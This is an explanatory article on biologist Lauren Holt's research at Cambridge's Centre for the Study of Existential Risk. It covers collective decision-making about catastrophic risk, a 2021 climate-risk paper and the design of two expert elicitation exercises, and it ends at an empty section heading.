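# Lauren Holt and collective decisions about global catastrophic risk

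## Lauren Holt's work and the ideas behind it

Lauren Holt is a biologist who has worked on global catastrophic risk, the risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide, including extinction. Holt did that work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge research centre whose staff study threats to the human species, how likely they are and how to reduce them. Such threats pose a problem of collective decision because everyone bears the risk, while a fairly small number of governments, companies and specialists make the choices that raise or lower it. Holt came to the problem from the study of animal societies, and has written more about what holds groups together and moves them to act than about how people should decide together.

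CSER's team page now describes Holt's job there in the past tense. A CSER post from October 2025 still called Holt a research affiliate, which is usually a looser tie than employment. CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a list of members on a Cambridge policy network's site, doesn't include Holt, but such lists are often incomplete. Most likely the staff job has ended and some affiliation continued after it.

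### From social wasps to catastrophic risk

Holt studied zoology at University College London, with an emphasis on genetics and evolution, and then did a doctorate at the University of Sussex on Malaysian hover wasps and ground-dwelling sweat bees. In CSER's interview *Meet the Researcher* (2021), Holt explained the appeal of these insects. A female usually joins a group and helps another female breed, sometimes an unrelated one, but she can still breed alone and occasionally does. Because helpers can leave, biologists can ask how they benefit from staying.

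One possible answer is that larger groups have a steadier food supply. If each forager's catch varies independently from day to day with variance σ², the average catch per forager in a group of n has variance σ²/n. A group of eight therefore has a quarter of the variance of a group of two, and its larvae should be less likely to go hungry in a bad spell. Holt tested this idea, calling it the central limit theorem, in the thesis *Genetic structure, reproductive skew, and the evolution of sociality*, which the Sussex repository posted in 2023, after Holt had moved to Cambridge. Holt made the food supply to hover wasp nests more erratic. If the wasps lived together because it steadied their food supply, they should have lost some of their young as a result. Holt found no effect on how often colonies aborted brood or on how fast the larvae developed. Some of the idea's assumptions did hold. For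 instance, smaller groups produced more brood per head but also removed brood at a higher rate.

The thesis also covered how hover wasps divide work. The wasps queue by age to inherit the egg-laying role. Using genetic markers, Holt found that daughters and nieces of the egg-layer were more likely to be at the bottom of the queue, where wasps forage hardest and where helping relatives does the most to pass on shared genes.

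After the doctorate, Holt studied light pollution and the social behaviour of banded mongooses, then joined CSER when the centre was looking for a biologist. CSER's biological risk group covers subjects from bioweapons to food security. Holt began with chronic disease and later moved to ecological collapse, with a two-year grant from the V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation for work on ecological narratives. The foundation also funded Holt's *Memetic Mythology for the End Times* (2023), a booklet of more than 180 pages on the use of stories before, during and after a catastrophe.

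### The vocabulary of risk and decision

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people and then passed would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The paper *Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks* distinguishes the two by scope (how many people an event affects), magnitude (how badly) and duration (for how long), with existential outcomes near the upper limit of all three.

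Researchers often split a risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the outside source of harm, a vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach what is vulnerable. If a new respiratory virus appears, for example, the virus is the hazard, and daily flights from the first outbreak expose a distant city to it. The city's vulnerabilities might include many people with untreated diabetes and hospitals with no spare beds. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, writes risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of the hazard and E is the value of what is exposed to it. Because the factors are multiplied, the risk falls close to zero if any one of them does. A city that cannot stop a virus from arising elsewhere can therefore still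 reduce its risk by suspending the flights or treating the diabetes.

Holt's early work at CSER fits this scheme. Chronic disease seldom threatens a whole civilisation by itself, but it counts as a vulnerability. Holt's profile at CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the humanities and social sciences, describes the subject as how chronic disease might interact with other catastrophes. Holt told CSER that COVID-19 had shown how fragile human health and the systems around it are, and that deadlier viruses would become more likely to jump between species as ecosystems break down. On that view, ecological damage also raises the hazard.

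In a deliberative method, participants hear evidence and exchange reasons before they reach a judgement, as a jury does. A participatory method gives people outside the usual circle of experts and officials a part in an inquiry or decision. A method can be deliberative without being participatory, as when a closed panel of virologists debates for a week, or participatory without being deliberative, as when a million people fill in an online survey. A decision is legitimate if the people bound by it have good reason to accept it. A government's decision to ground flights could come at exactly the right moment and meet no protest but still lack legitimacy.

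### Selection among groups

Holt's interest in human groups grew out of research on insects. "I think there are a lot of universal principles of social organization," Holt told CSER, referring to both insects and humans. The idea predates Holt's post in Cambridge. The University of Exeter's *Lauren Holt* page, from the time of the mongoose research, lists an interest in physical principles that might organise both human societies and insect colonies. Holt didn't argue for the view in either place. The closest thing to a test is Holt's thesis, in which one proposed universal benefit of group living failed an important prediction in one species. That result hardly settles the matter, but it leaves the shared principles as a hunch. Human groups also differ from wasp colonies because people disagree about what is worth protecting and have to talk it through.

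Multi-level selection is the idea that natural selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. An invented example shows how this can work. Two groups each have 100 animals, with 80 helpers in the first and 20 in the second. Each animal has one offspring plus twice the fraction of helpers in its group, minus half an offspring if it is a helper. In the first group, each helper then has 2.1 offspring and each non-helper 2.6; in the second, the figures are 0.9 and 1.4. The share of helpers therefore falls in both groups, from 80 to about 76 per cent in the first and from 20 to about 14 per cent in the second. But the first group grows to 220 and the second only to 130, so the share of helpers in the whole population rises from 50 to about 53 per cent.

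Holt said that this way of thinking is useful for understanding human behaviour under collective existential risks, but did not explain how. The first half of the arithmetic carries over easily. A country that burns less coal bears the cost itself and shares the benefit with everyone, much like a helper among non-helpers. The second half is harder to apply, because helpers gained ground only when one group outgrew another, and when a danger threatens the whole planet there is no other, more careful planet to outgrow ours. People can write rules that reward restraint, but restraint then depends on agreement and enforcement rather than selection.

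Holt retells the idea as a story in "The Omega Point", one of two narratives composed for the booklet. The title comes from the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who used the phrase for a final state of maximal complexity on Earth. An ant colony cannot exist without ants, or ants without genes. In the same way, Holt argues, cities, economies and even artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a human's) depend on bacteria and living ecosystems, so a planet moving towards maximal complexity must keep all its lower layers. This is at least an argument, though it is about dependence and has little to do with selection. It is also in tension with the other narrative, "Earth Alchemy", where Holt accepts that a world of only humans and their technology could come about and become locked in. If such a world is possible, technology depends less on living nature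 than "The Omega Point" claims. Holt presents both narratives as experiments in revaluing nature, which is perhaps why Holt doesn't try to reconcile them in the booklet.

### Gaia and Medea

The scientist James Lovelock proposed Gaia theory, the view that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for complex life. Holt told CSER that the theory in part treats the biosphere, or all life on Earth, as the largest unit of selection. Evolutionary biologists have long objected to this part because selection needs variants that compete or reproduce, and there is only one biosphere, which has no offspring. One reply is that persistence alone can count as a kind of selection, because a biosphere that destroyed the conditions it needs would no longer be around for anybody to study.

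Holt called the Medea hypothesis the "dark mirror" of Gaia. According to the hypothesis, life, as a rule, might drive mass extinctions instead of keeping conditions stable. The name comes from the mother in Greek myth who kills her own children. As evidence, Holt pointed to the many mass extinctions in the fossil record and to the rarity of life in the universe. Neither is strong evidence as it stands. An extinction supports the hypothesis only if living things caused it, and the most famous one, which killed off the dinosaurs, followed an asteroid impact. Astronomers have examined too few planets to know how rare life is, and it might be rare because it seldom gets started.

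Holt was interested in the two theories mainly as framings, grounded in science but with the appeal of a story, that could move people to act on climate change and the loss of species. In the booklet, Holt describes Gaia as perhaps one of the only successful modern myths that protect nature. That success is not evidence that the theory is true, but which myth people believe affects whether they see reason to leave ecosystems alone, as Gaia suggests, or to manage them, as Medea does. Holt's advice in "Earth Alchemy", to give land back and let it regenerate without interference, is consistent with Gaia.

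### Lost freedom and capitalism

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted existential risks into four kinds, from sudden extinction ("bangs") to a slow drift away from everything people value ("whimpers"). Speaking to CSER, Holt described often thinking in two broader categories: events that wipe out the species, and changes so radical that humans turn into something else, for instance by steering their own evolution from carbon-based to silicon-based life. Holt also described futures between these two, in which people remain recognisably human but live so differently that the quality of their existence changes, for better or worse. Holt thought two such futures were bad enough to count as existential. In one, humanity separates itself completely from nature, possibly after every other species has died out. The other drastically and permanently restricts human freedom.

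Holt stated the point about freedom without arguing for it. The definition of existential risk partly supports it, since a permanent and drastic loss of potential need not involve anyone's death. It is harder to say who should judge that such a loss has occurred. Holt recommended novels about these in-between futures, including Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which most citizens are perfectly content. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant approach in the field defines existential risk by ethical assumptions that most people do not share, including the transhumanist hope of transcending human biology. Holt plainly does not share that hope, but Holt's list also rests on value judgements, and someone who prizes safety above liberty, or cares little for wild places, would draw up a different one.

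Holt counts lost freedom as existential. This implies, though Holt did not say so in the interview, that a government would be swapping one existential outcome for another if it removed the danger of engineered pandemics by permanently ending people's say over how they live, even if the scheme worked well.

Holt was blunter about capitalism, saying that in its current form it "presents an existential threat across multiple domains". Holt gives no argument for this in the interview but gives part of one in the booklet. Holt writes there that capitalist ideas of the good life teach people to value material success and leave little attention for protecting nature. Holt adds that even 2 per cent growth is a problem on a finite planet, citing the economist Partha Dasgupta's review of the economics of biodiversity. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about 35 years. Whether the damage doubles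 too depends on how much energy and material each unit of output takes, which economists disagree about. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that capitalism drives ecological harm. To call capitalism an existential threat, Holt would also need to show that this harm could lead to extinction or permanent loss. Holt does not want to speed capitalism up so that it collapses sooner, and describes that wish in the booklet as one example of apocalyptic thinking leading people to do terrible things.

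### Stories and collective action

Holt has published very little on collective decision-making as such. Holt appears to have written no paper on deliberative democracy, on how to weigh expert judgement against public judgement, or on AI governance. Holt co-wrote a 2021 paper on climate change and the failure to act on extreme risks, took part in two expert exercises with dozens of co-authors, and helped to run an audio workshop on the value of biodiversity. The booklet, which is about persuasion, is the longest statement in Holt's own voice.

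Holt starts from the meme, the biologist Richard Dawkins's name for a piece of information that evolves as it spreads from mind to mind. Memes that travel together form a "memeplex", such as a religion or a currency. Holt reasons that people and societies have room for only so many of these, and that ecological warnings, which mostly arrive as scientific reports, lose out to livelier stories about wealth and technological progress. Because people rarely give up one story without a better one to replace it, Holt argues that those who want action should build stories around the facts, as Rachel Carson did when she opened *Silent Spring* with a fable about a blighted town. Holt supports this with examples from literature, religion and history. These make it plausible that a good story helps, but they can't show how much, because they don't compare people who heard the same facts with and without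 the story. Leaders may also be slow to act because action has disadvantages for them, whatever story they believe.

Holt writes that in an ideal world each person would have time to study nature and reach their own conclusions about its value, but that in a crisis stories serve as a shorthand. This seems right as a description of life after a collapse. It is less convincing for the period before one, which the booklet also covers, because a citizens' assembly can hear evidence, deliberate and reach a judgement within a few months. Holt also observes that the response to COVID-19 proved that the public will accept swift, top-down government when key actors find the threat compelling enough. In that passage, Holt does not address the question of legitimacy, which is whether people had good reason to accept what governments did.

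Holt is nonetheless alert to how persuasion can go wrong. The booklet advises anyone rallying a group in a crisis to avoid the language of war and divine command. It also warns against the strongman who promises to take care of everything if people give up their agency, and Holt sees a similar temptation in the growing willingness to hand power to AI systems. Holt has studied how Scientology and the QAnon conspiracy movement won their followers, but declines to describe the techniques in detail, calling them "manipulative and controlling". The proposed alternative is to build something good and let people leave their old story for it if they choose. Holt's preface also promises a Hippocratic oath for people who make and spread such stories. Both safeguards depend on the storyteller's restraint, and the audience's role is to accept or refuse the story.

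## Why societies fail to act together on extreme risks

In the booklet, Holt mostly blames weak stories for the failure to act on ecological warnings. *Assessing Climate Change’s Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2021), a paper Holt co-wrote two years earlier, gives a broader explanation that also includes institutions, incentives and inequality. It was published in the journal *Futures* and has seven authors: the philosopher Simon Beard, Holt, Shahar Avin, Asaf Tzachor, Luke Kemp, Phil Torres and Haydn Belfield. A note credits the overall argument mainly to the lead author, so readers can't tell which parts, if any, are Holt's.

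In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan described how nuclear war could cause a global catastrophe through a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun. Beard, Holt and colleagues found no comparably clear account for climate change. Most studies trace how emissions raise temperatures and how higher temperatures cause damage, but leave out how people would respond. People might cut emissions faster, but one country might also try to cool the planet on its own, or states might use force to secure the remaining farmland.

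Humans live almost everywhere on Earth, so the authors argue that a change threatens global catastrophe only if it is too profound or too rapid for people to adapt to, demands more coordination than they can manage, or works against their efforts to adapt. They doubt that greenhouse warming is profound or rapid enough by itself. That leaves the other two conditions, which is why much of their climate paper is about collective action.

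### Boundaries, systems and obstacles

The framework starts with planetary boundaries, nine limits based on the stable conditions of the Holocene, the roughly 11,700-year period in which civilisation arose. In the 2015 assessment it used, climate change was in a zone of increasing risk, while the loss of healthy ecosystems and the disruption of nitrogen and phosphorus flows were in the high-risk zone. Conditions have since worsened. According to *Two risk reports map a fracturing governance landscape*, the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report counts seven of the nine boundaries as breached, most recently the one for ocean acidification.

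We can't tell from a breached planetary boundary how many people will suffer. Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh therefore proposed considering the boundaries together with humanity's resilience, to find the range of change over which irreversible loss goes from nearly impossible to nearly certain. Beard, Holt and colleagues adopt the idea but acknowledge that researchers have applied it only informally.

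The next part of the framework comes from earlier work by Avin and others at CSER. A critical system is one that must work normally for people to survive as they now live, and its safety boundary is how much disturbance it can take before it stops supporting them. Failure can spread through natural global processes, networks that people have built, or things that copy themselves, such as pests and ideologies. Obstacles to prevention exist at the individual, interpersonal and institutional levels, and beyond any single institution.

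Suppose a new fungus attacks wheat. The critical system is food production, and the fungus crosses the safety boundary when it destroys more grain than reserves can replace. The fungus multiplies, winds carry its spores, and grain ships take them to other continents. A farmer may not recognise the disease, and neighbours may each wait for someone else to burn a field first. The agriculture ministry may have no budget for rare threats, and no world body may have the power to stop the ships. Better fungicide would solve none of these last four problems. The authors similarly distinguish hazard from vulnerability and exposure, and conclude that laws and institutions can reduce the latter two because they are largely social.

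### Unsexy risks and powerful actors

Two theories of governance failure offer explanations for why governments don't remove such obstacles. Karin Kuhlemann describes "unsexy" risks, in which the combined actions of many people slowly reduce access to resources until, within the lifetime of their youngest members, societies can no longer meet basic needs. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are "sexy" by comparison, because they are quick and technological. Unsexy risks are harder to monitor, and they involve ordinary activities such as consuming and having children. Each generation can also ask why it should be the one to make sacrifices, and people get used to conditions as they worsen.

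Nick Bostrom's theory is about the structure of world politics. In what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", states have limited means to prevent crimes, the world has limited means to govern itself, and people have very diverse motives. Such a world is vulnerable to technologies that let small groups cause mass destruction. It is also vulnerable when powerful actors have incentives to cause devastation, or when many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up. Bostrom places climate change in the last category, though he doesn't expect it to do enough harm to be a significant global catastrophic risk.

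Both theorists thus discuss climate change as a problem of coordinating many people who each do a little harm. Beard, Holt and colleagues add that a few actors, such as fossil fuel companies, have strong economic and political incentives to do a great deal of harm, and that this may be even harder to resolve. They give no argument for this comparison, and it could go either way. A government can find and regulate twenty companies more easily than a billion drivers. But the companies each stand to lose billions, so they have good reason to spend heavily on lobbying, while people who would each gain only a little from a stable climate have hardly any reason to organise. Which problem is harder probably depends on how easily money buys political influence.

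The point about powerful actors is in tension with the paper's later claim that cutting emissions "is not a prisoner's dilemma; it is a problem of framing". In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, but each does better still by leaving the effort to others. If a country must pay 10 to cut its emissions and gets back only 3 in climate benefits, while the rest of the world gets 30, it will wait for others to act. But if cleaner air is worth another 8 to its own citizens, the country gains 11 for a cost of 10 and should cut emissions whatever others do. The paper cites estimates that the health costs of coal power in the United States are between 0.8 and 5.6 times the economic value it adds. If these are right, a country that burns less coal sacrifices less than the comparison with helper wasps suggests. But a coal company doesn't receive the value of those health benefits,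 so reframing the problem won't change its finances.

### The death spiral

The authors' main illustration is a "global systems death spiral", in which failing ecosystems and failing societies make each other worse. In their example, climate change damages the biosphere, which reduces food supplies. Food shortages then destabilise politics, and this instability damages the biosphere further.

The evidence is strongest for the first step. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, is highly confident that climate change is already harming ecosystems on land. Its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, reports that climate change is restricting the ranges of nearly half of threatened mammal species and a quarter of threatened birds.

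There is also good evidence that biosphere loss harms farming, through poorer soils and fewer pollinating insects, but it is much less clear that this harm could become a global food crisis. The authors cite a projection that about 4°C of warming could cut maize yields in Africa by 19 per cent and bean yields by 68 per cent, but this covers climate change in general and doesn't isolate the effect of species loss. They rely on their own initial research for the claim that such effects could leave the world unable to feed itself adequately. They also report that Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza think ecological loss is unlikely to threaten civilisation, partly because species from elsewhere often replace the ones that a place loses.

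The evidence that food shortages and other climate stresses lead to political breakdown is mixed. One review found that extreme weather affects violence more than slow climate trends do, and that climate affects small-scale conflict more than war between states. War games run for a British government report pointed to more international conflict, but war games only show what their players expect. Baum and colleagues listed 14 routes to a nuclear exchange and 60 past incidents that might have led to one, which suggests that states have been good at defusing crises. Climate change might make them worse at it, but the authors knew of no rigorous assessment of whether it would.

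To complete the feedback loop, the paper cites research that found conflict and instability to be among the most significant drivers of biodiversity loss, because monitoring, governance and property rights break down. This is plausible as a general tendency, though war sometimes has the opposite effect. Wildlife has flourished in Korea's demilitarised zone, for example, because people stay out.

Even if every link is real, the loop may not sustain itself. Suppose each of the three links between biosphere, food and politics passes on half of the damage it receives, measured in some common unit. A shock of 10 units to the biosphere then comes back as 1.25, then as about 0.16, and the total damage to the biosphere settles at about 11.4. If each link passes on 90 per cent, the total is about 37. The damage grows without limit only if the links together return at least as much as they receive.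 The paper does not estimate these strengths and describes its framework as qualitative. The spiral is therefore a hypothesis about how a catastrophe could happen, and the paper gives no reason to think it likely.

### Halstead's objections

CSER's *What is Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk?* (2021) mentions that the authors also posted the paper on the EA Forum, a discussion site used by many people who work on catastrophic risk. John Halstead, whose research on climate engineering the paper cites, objected there that it overstated the danger to food. Halstead wrote that yields of almost all crops had risen by 200 per cent since 1980 despite about 0.8°C of warming. Yields have risen, but that figure looks too high, since world cereal yields have only roughly doubled in that time. Halstead added that studies expect yields to rise by a further 25 to 150 per cent by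 2050, while the climate losses in the paper are typically up to 20 per cent for major crops at 5°C. A 25 per cent rise followed by a 20 per cent fall would leave yields where they started, with more people to feed, but this combines the lowest growth forecast with far more warming than scientists expect by 2050. Halstead also doubted that phosphorus would run short, citing a report that known reserves would last 300 to 400 years.

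Halstead also objected to the paper's figure for extinctions, a 2004 estimate that climate change could commit 15 to 37 per cent of species to extinction by mid-century. Other scientists have criticised that estimate heavily. Halstead preferred a synthesis of many studies, cited in an IPBES report, which estimated that climate change would put 5 per cent of species at risk of extinction with 2°C of warming and 16 per cent with 4.3°C. Being at risk is a weaker condition than being committed to extinction, so the two estimates are even further apart than the percentages suggest.

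One of the authors replied that the paper had acknowledged the great rise in food production, and that its concern was how vulnerable the supply is to sudden global disruption. The author wanted researchers to ask how a hazard affects interdependent critical systems, rather than whether it is a catastrophe. This is a fair defence, because average harvests can rise for decades and crops can still fail in several exporting countries in the same year. But the objection weakens the spiral, because a world that grows more food than it needs can absorb a bigger shock. Another commenter, who had studied the question for German policymakers, expected global supply to improve and famines to come from unequal access, and worried more about the unrest that might follow.

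### Remedies that involve choosing together

Many of the paper's proposals, such as national risk registers and spare capacity in critical systems, are tasks for officials and planners, but a few concern how people make decisions together. The paper suggests representing future generations in policymaking and protecting them from the whims of party politics. It doesn't say who would speak for people not yet born, or what would stop that representative from promoting personal opinions, since the people represented couldn't object.

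They also suggest "tail risk treaties", an idea Kemp had developed with Catherine Rhodes. States would commit in advance to strong measures that take effect if things turn out worse than expected, for instance if warming passes a set level by a set date. Governments should find this easier to accept than immediate emissions cuts, since those that think the bad outcome unlikely give up little by signing. For the same reason, signing is weak evidence that they would comply if the measures were triggered. Such a treaty would need a trigger that nobody can plausibly dispute, and penalties for states that back out. It would have some claim to legitimacy because the states bound by it would have agreed beforehand, although their citizens might not have.

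Note 15 contains the proposal closest to a participatory method. The authors recommend drawing on local knowledge, working from the bottom up to find suitable solutions, and building consensus for them. They add that they aren't arguing against top-down policies aimed at making large economic and political actors do their part. The combination makes sense if powerful companies are a large part of the problem, since a village that agrees on how to manage its floodplain still can't make an oil company change its plans. The authors don't say in the note what should happen when the local consensus and the top-down policy conflict.

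### Inequality

In note 7, the authors observe that most victims of a climate catastrophe would probably be poor people in marginalised communities. The catastrophe would also undermine the global systems that help societies withstand shocks, which now mainly benefit wealthy people in privileged societies. The authors think such inequalities affect how people see, study and manage catastrophes, and may add greatly to the risk, but they don't explain how. Perhaps people with the power to prevent a catastrophe worry more about losing the systems they depend on than about harms that would reach other people first.

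Florian Jehn and colleagues make the case at greater length in a more recent preprint, *Inequality’s contribution to global catastrophic risk*, which reviews research on past collapses and modern disasters. Jehn (2026) summarised the argument as two pathways: inequality erodes trust and the sharing of information, which makes collective action harder, and it particularly damages democracies, which Jehn considers the best hope of surviving future hazards. The preprint supports this view with evidence that far fewer people die in disasters in democracies, especially more equal ones, and that democracies seem to invest the most in preventing global catastrophes.

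Trust plausibly leads to collective action, because people are more willing to make sacrifices if they expect others to do the same. The disaster figures are harder to interpret because many democracies are also rich, and rich countries can afford sturdy buildings and good hospitals under any form of government. A fair comparison would need countries of similar wealth. Jehn and colleagues conclude that redistribution is necessary to avoid the worst catastrophes. That is a stronger claim than that inequality is one risk factor, since other measures might reduce the same risk. The trust pathway also operates mainly within societies, so it only indirectly supports note 7, which is largely about inequality between them.

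Kemp has since taken a stronger position. According to the Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality*, a write-up of an event with Kemp, rising inequality underlies every major societal collapse, and elites block reform because their privileges depend on the existing system. Even if inequality was present in every major collapse, that wouldn't show it was the cause, because nearly all large states in history have been very unequal. A better test would be whether more equal states lasted longer.

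### Testing individuals and groups

Societies might fail to manage extreme risks because individuals misjudge them, or because people who judge them well still fail to cooperate. *Stage 1 Registered Report* describes a planned experiment on collective decision-making under extinction risk that is meant to separate these two causes. Participants face an extinction risk either alone or in a public goods game, where each player can benefit from what others contribute. If people take too many risks even when alone, poor understanding is at least part of the problem. A failure to cooperate is the likelier cause if they do well alone but badly in groups. The researchers also plan to test two remedies: teaching people the best strategy and letting groups coordinate by voting. They do not appear to have published any results yet.

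Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) studied how individuals handle extinction risk in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*. People chose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one that could end their chance to earn. In one version players kept their past earnings after extinction, and in the other they lost everything. The best strategy depends on the version. In an invented example with 100 rounds, the safe option pays 1 point per round, while the risky option pays 2 but has a 5 per cent chance of extinction, in which case that round pays nothing. A player who keeps past earnings should gamble only when the rounds still to come are worth less than 18 points, which means playing safe for 87 rounds and gambling in the last 13. A player who could lose everything should never gamble, because past and future earnings together are always worth too much to risk. Maier and colleagues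 found that people understood the difference between the versions and that their choices broadly followed the best strategy.

*Decision making under extinction risk* (2025) reports three experiments in which participants made systematic mistakes: they chased their losses, responded too little to the size of the stakes, and neglected opportunity costs. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds with extinction risks of 2.5, 5 or 10 per cent, and could pay a small fixed sum to halve the risk in the current round. The same payment therefore removed 5 percentage points of risk in a 10 per cent round but only 1.25 in a 2.5 per cent round. Even so, participants spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

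These findings suggest that education might help, but they don't show how much individual error contributes to the failure of whole societies. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which players had to reach a shared target to avoid a loss. Letting them answer a few simple questions about their hopes and satisfaction reversed their inaction. Players who contributed a lot expected to reach the target and pressed the others to do more, while free riders quickly lost hope and gave less. This gives some support to the consensus building in note 15, at least for small groups whose members can see how the others feel. The game doesn't test the paper's harder case, in which a few players profit from the danger and have far more power than the rest.

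## How Holt's projects gathered people's judgements

Holt took part in three projects that collected other people's judgements. Two were expert elicitations, in which organisers follow a set procedure to collect and combine specialists' views. Kemp, Adam and colleagues, in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, searched for emerging issues in the engineering of living things. Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021), in *80 questions for UK biological security*, chose research questions about protecting Britain from disease, invasive species and biological weapons. Holt was one of 36 authors on the horizon scan and one of 39 on the questions paper, and neither paper makes clear which items Holt proposed or supported. For the third project, Holt ran an audio workshop on the value of biodiversity with the artist Bram Thomas Arnold.

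### Choosing the experts

A small panel picked the participants for each of the two elicitations. Holt sat on neither panel, but Catherine Rhodes, Lalitha Sundaram and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, all then at CSER, sat on both. For the horizon scan, the panel recruited 38 people from more than a dozen countries on six continents, 23 of them natural scientists and 15 from the humanities and social sciences. Half of the 38 had not taken part in CSER's previous scan in 2017, which had 27 participants from Britain and the United States.

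For the 80 questions, the panel invited 59 experts and 41 accepted. They came from 12 universities, five government agencies and five other institutes, and included one business representative and one parliamentarian. These 41 then consulted another 168 experts, 60 of whom supplied their own questions. The participants chose these additional experts from their own networks and the panel did not screen the choices, so the extra consultation probably added more knowledge than variety of outlook.

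### From 83 issues to 20

The scan used a protocol called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate". It developed from the Delphi technique, in which experts give their judgements privately, learn what others think, and then judge again.

The final list of issues included the spread of "cloud labs", automated laboratories that run experiments for customers over the internet. They let people without a laboratory do advanced biology, but the operator may never learn why a customer wants a particular experiment. Participants each suggested two to five issues, which had to be novel, plausible and high-impact. Each issue also had to be narrow, such as a coming change in the rules for genetically modified crops rather than genetically modified crops in general. After merging duplicates, the organisers had 83 issues.

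Participants then gave every issue a score from 0 to 1,000 for its overall suitability, without using the same score twice. Some people score generously and others harshly, so the organisers converted each score x into a z-score, z = (x − m)/s, where m is the average of that participant's scores and s is the standard deviation of those scores, which measures their spread.

Suppose three participants score cloud labs (the numbers are invented). The first gives 650, and that participant's scores have an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so z is 1.5. The second also gives 650, but with an average of 400 and a standard deviation of 250, so z is 1. The third gives 450, with an average of 600 and a standard deviation of 150, so z is −1. The mean of the three z-scores is 0.5, which puts cloud labs moderately above the average issue.

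The organisers ranked the issues by this mean and kept the top 41. The method treats harsh and generous scorers fairly, but the mean hides that one person in the example thought cloud labs a poor choice. The scores also don't show whether that person found the issue implausible, unimportant or already well known. The organisers considered scoring the three qualities separately but decided that the extra work would bring little benefit. That may be right for bioengineering in general, but using a single score is a drawback for studying catastrophes, because an unlikely disaster and a likely nuisance can get the same score.

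At least two "cynics" researched each shortlisted issue before a one-day workshop in Cambridge in October 2019, which only 25 of the 38 participants attended. They discussed each issue for only about ten minutes, and the person who had proposed it could not speak until at least three others had. After each discussion, everyone scored the issue again anonymously. The facilitator did not push for consensus, since the scan's deliberative format was meant to let people learn from each other without giving in to pressure.

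The second round of scoring changed the order a great deal. Of the final 20 issues, 11 had been outside the top 20 in the first round, as had four of the final top five. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, this suggests that deliberation was effective in changing people's views. But choosing 20 of the 41 shortlisted issues at random would have brought in about ten from outside the original top 20 (20 × 21/41 ≈ 10.2), so the first ranking was almost no guide to which shortlisted issues would survive. Discussion may well have changed people's minds, but a third of the original scorers were also absent, and the shortlisted issues may have started with such similar scores that small changes were enough to reorder them. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have needed a comparison group that scored the issues twice without discussing them.

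In another experiment, they secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Four of the nine issues from the first pair of "devil's advocates" (44 per cent) reached the final list, compared with about 22 per cent of everyone else's. The difference is encouraging, but with only nine issues it could easily be luck. The nine issues were also barely more novel than the rest, since on average 68 per cent of participants had already heard of them, against 70 per cent for issues overall.

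The final list is unranked, to avoid false precision, and groups the issues by when they are likely to matter most. The five issues expected to matter within five years include cloud labs and the growing influence of philanthropists on bioscience. The second worried participants because private donors are not accountable in the way public funders are. A charitable foundation also paid for the scan, though according to the paper, funders had no role in its design. One of the six issues expected to matter in ten years or more is the malicious use of neurochemistry, for instance by a government that drugs its population to make it more subservient. If such control became permanent, it would be close to the loss of freedom that Holt counts as an existential outcome.

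### From 450 questions to 80

In the other exercise, participants each submitted between 5 and 25 research questions. Each question had to be answerable by a realistic study and have a factual answer that did not depend on value judgements. The organisers merged overlapping questions and sorted the remaining 450 into six categories. In June 2019, 32 participants voted for the top 10 per cent in every category they knew well enough. Seven people voted in only one category, and eight voted in all six.

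The workshop took place in Cambridge that July, with 35 participants. Small groups reworded the questions, dropped weak ones and sorted the rest into gold, silver and bronze. The facilitators, who all came from the original panel, looked for consensus on each question and allowed majority voting only in the final session. That session began with 80 gold, 47 silver and 46 bronze questions. Participants demoted 11 gold questions and promoted 11 others, which left a final list of 80.

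The two elicitations combined judgements differently. People who discuss a question until they agree can improve it, whereas people who score it can only accept or reject it as written. But people who must agree aloud may defer to the most senior or most stubborn person, which the horizon scan's anonymous scoring was designed to prevent. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not endorse every question on the list.

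One of the questions the group chose, about six months before COVID-19 reached Britain, was how the country could quarantine people effectively and which measures would best get them to comply. Another was how public perception of biological risks compares with expert assessment. A third was what counts as "dual use" research (research that could be used to help or harm people) and "who decides?"

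The last of these is hard to reconcile with the rule against value judgements, because a researcher can find out who currently decides what counts as dual use, but not who ought to. The question of which principles, if any, Britain should adopt for species that scientists create or bring back from extinction has the same problem. Although the rule makes sense for a research agenda, because laboratory research can't settle moral disagreements, it leaves out much of what makes biosecurity a matter of legitimacy. The quarantine question, for instance, covers how to get people to comply, but not when a government would be justified in confining them.

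Other questions on the list are about how to hear a broad range of voices on risks and benefits, and how to involve wider communities when research raises dual-use concerns. The group evidently thought public involvement deserved study, though the exercise itself included none.

Participants rated research questions, not the risks themselves, and only six of the 80 questions fall under bioengineering, compared with 18 under disease. The list is easy to misread as a ranking of risks. One article in the press coverage that CSER collected is headed "Bioengineering threats rated as a top biosecurity risk".

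### How far to trust the lists

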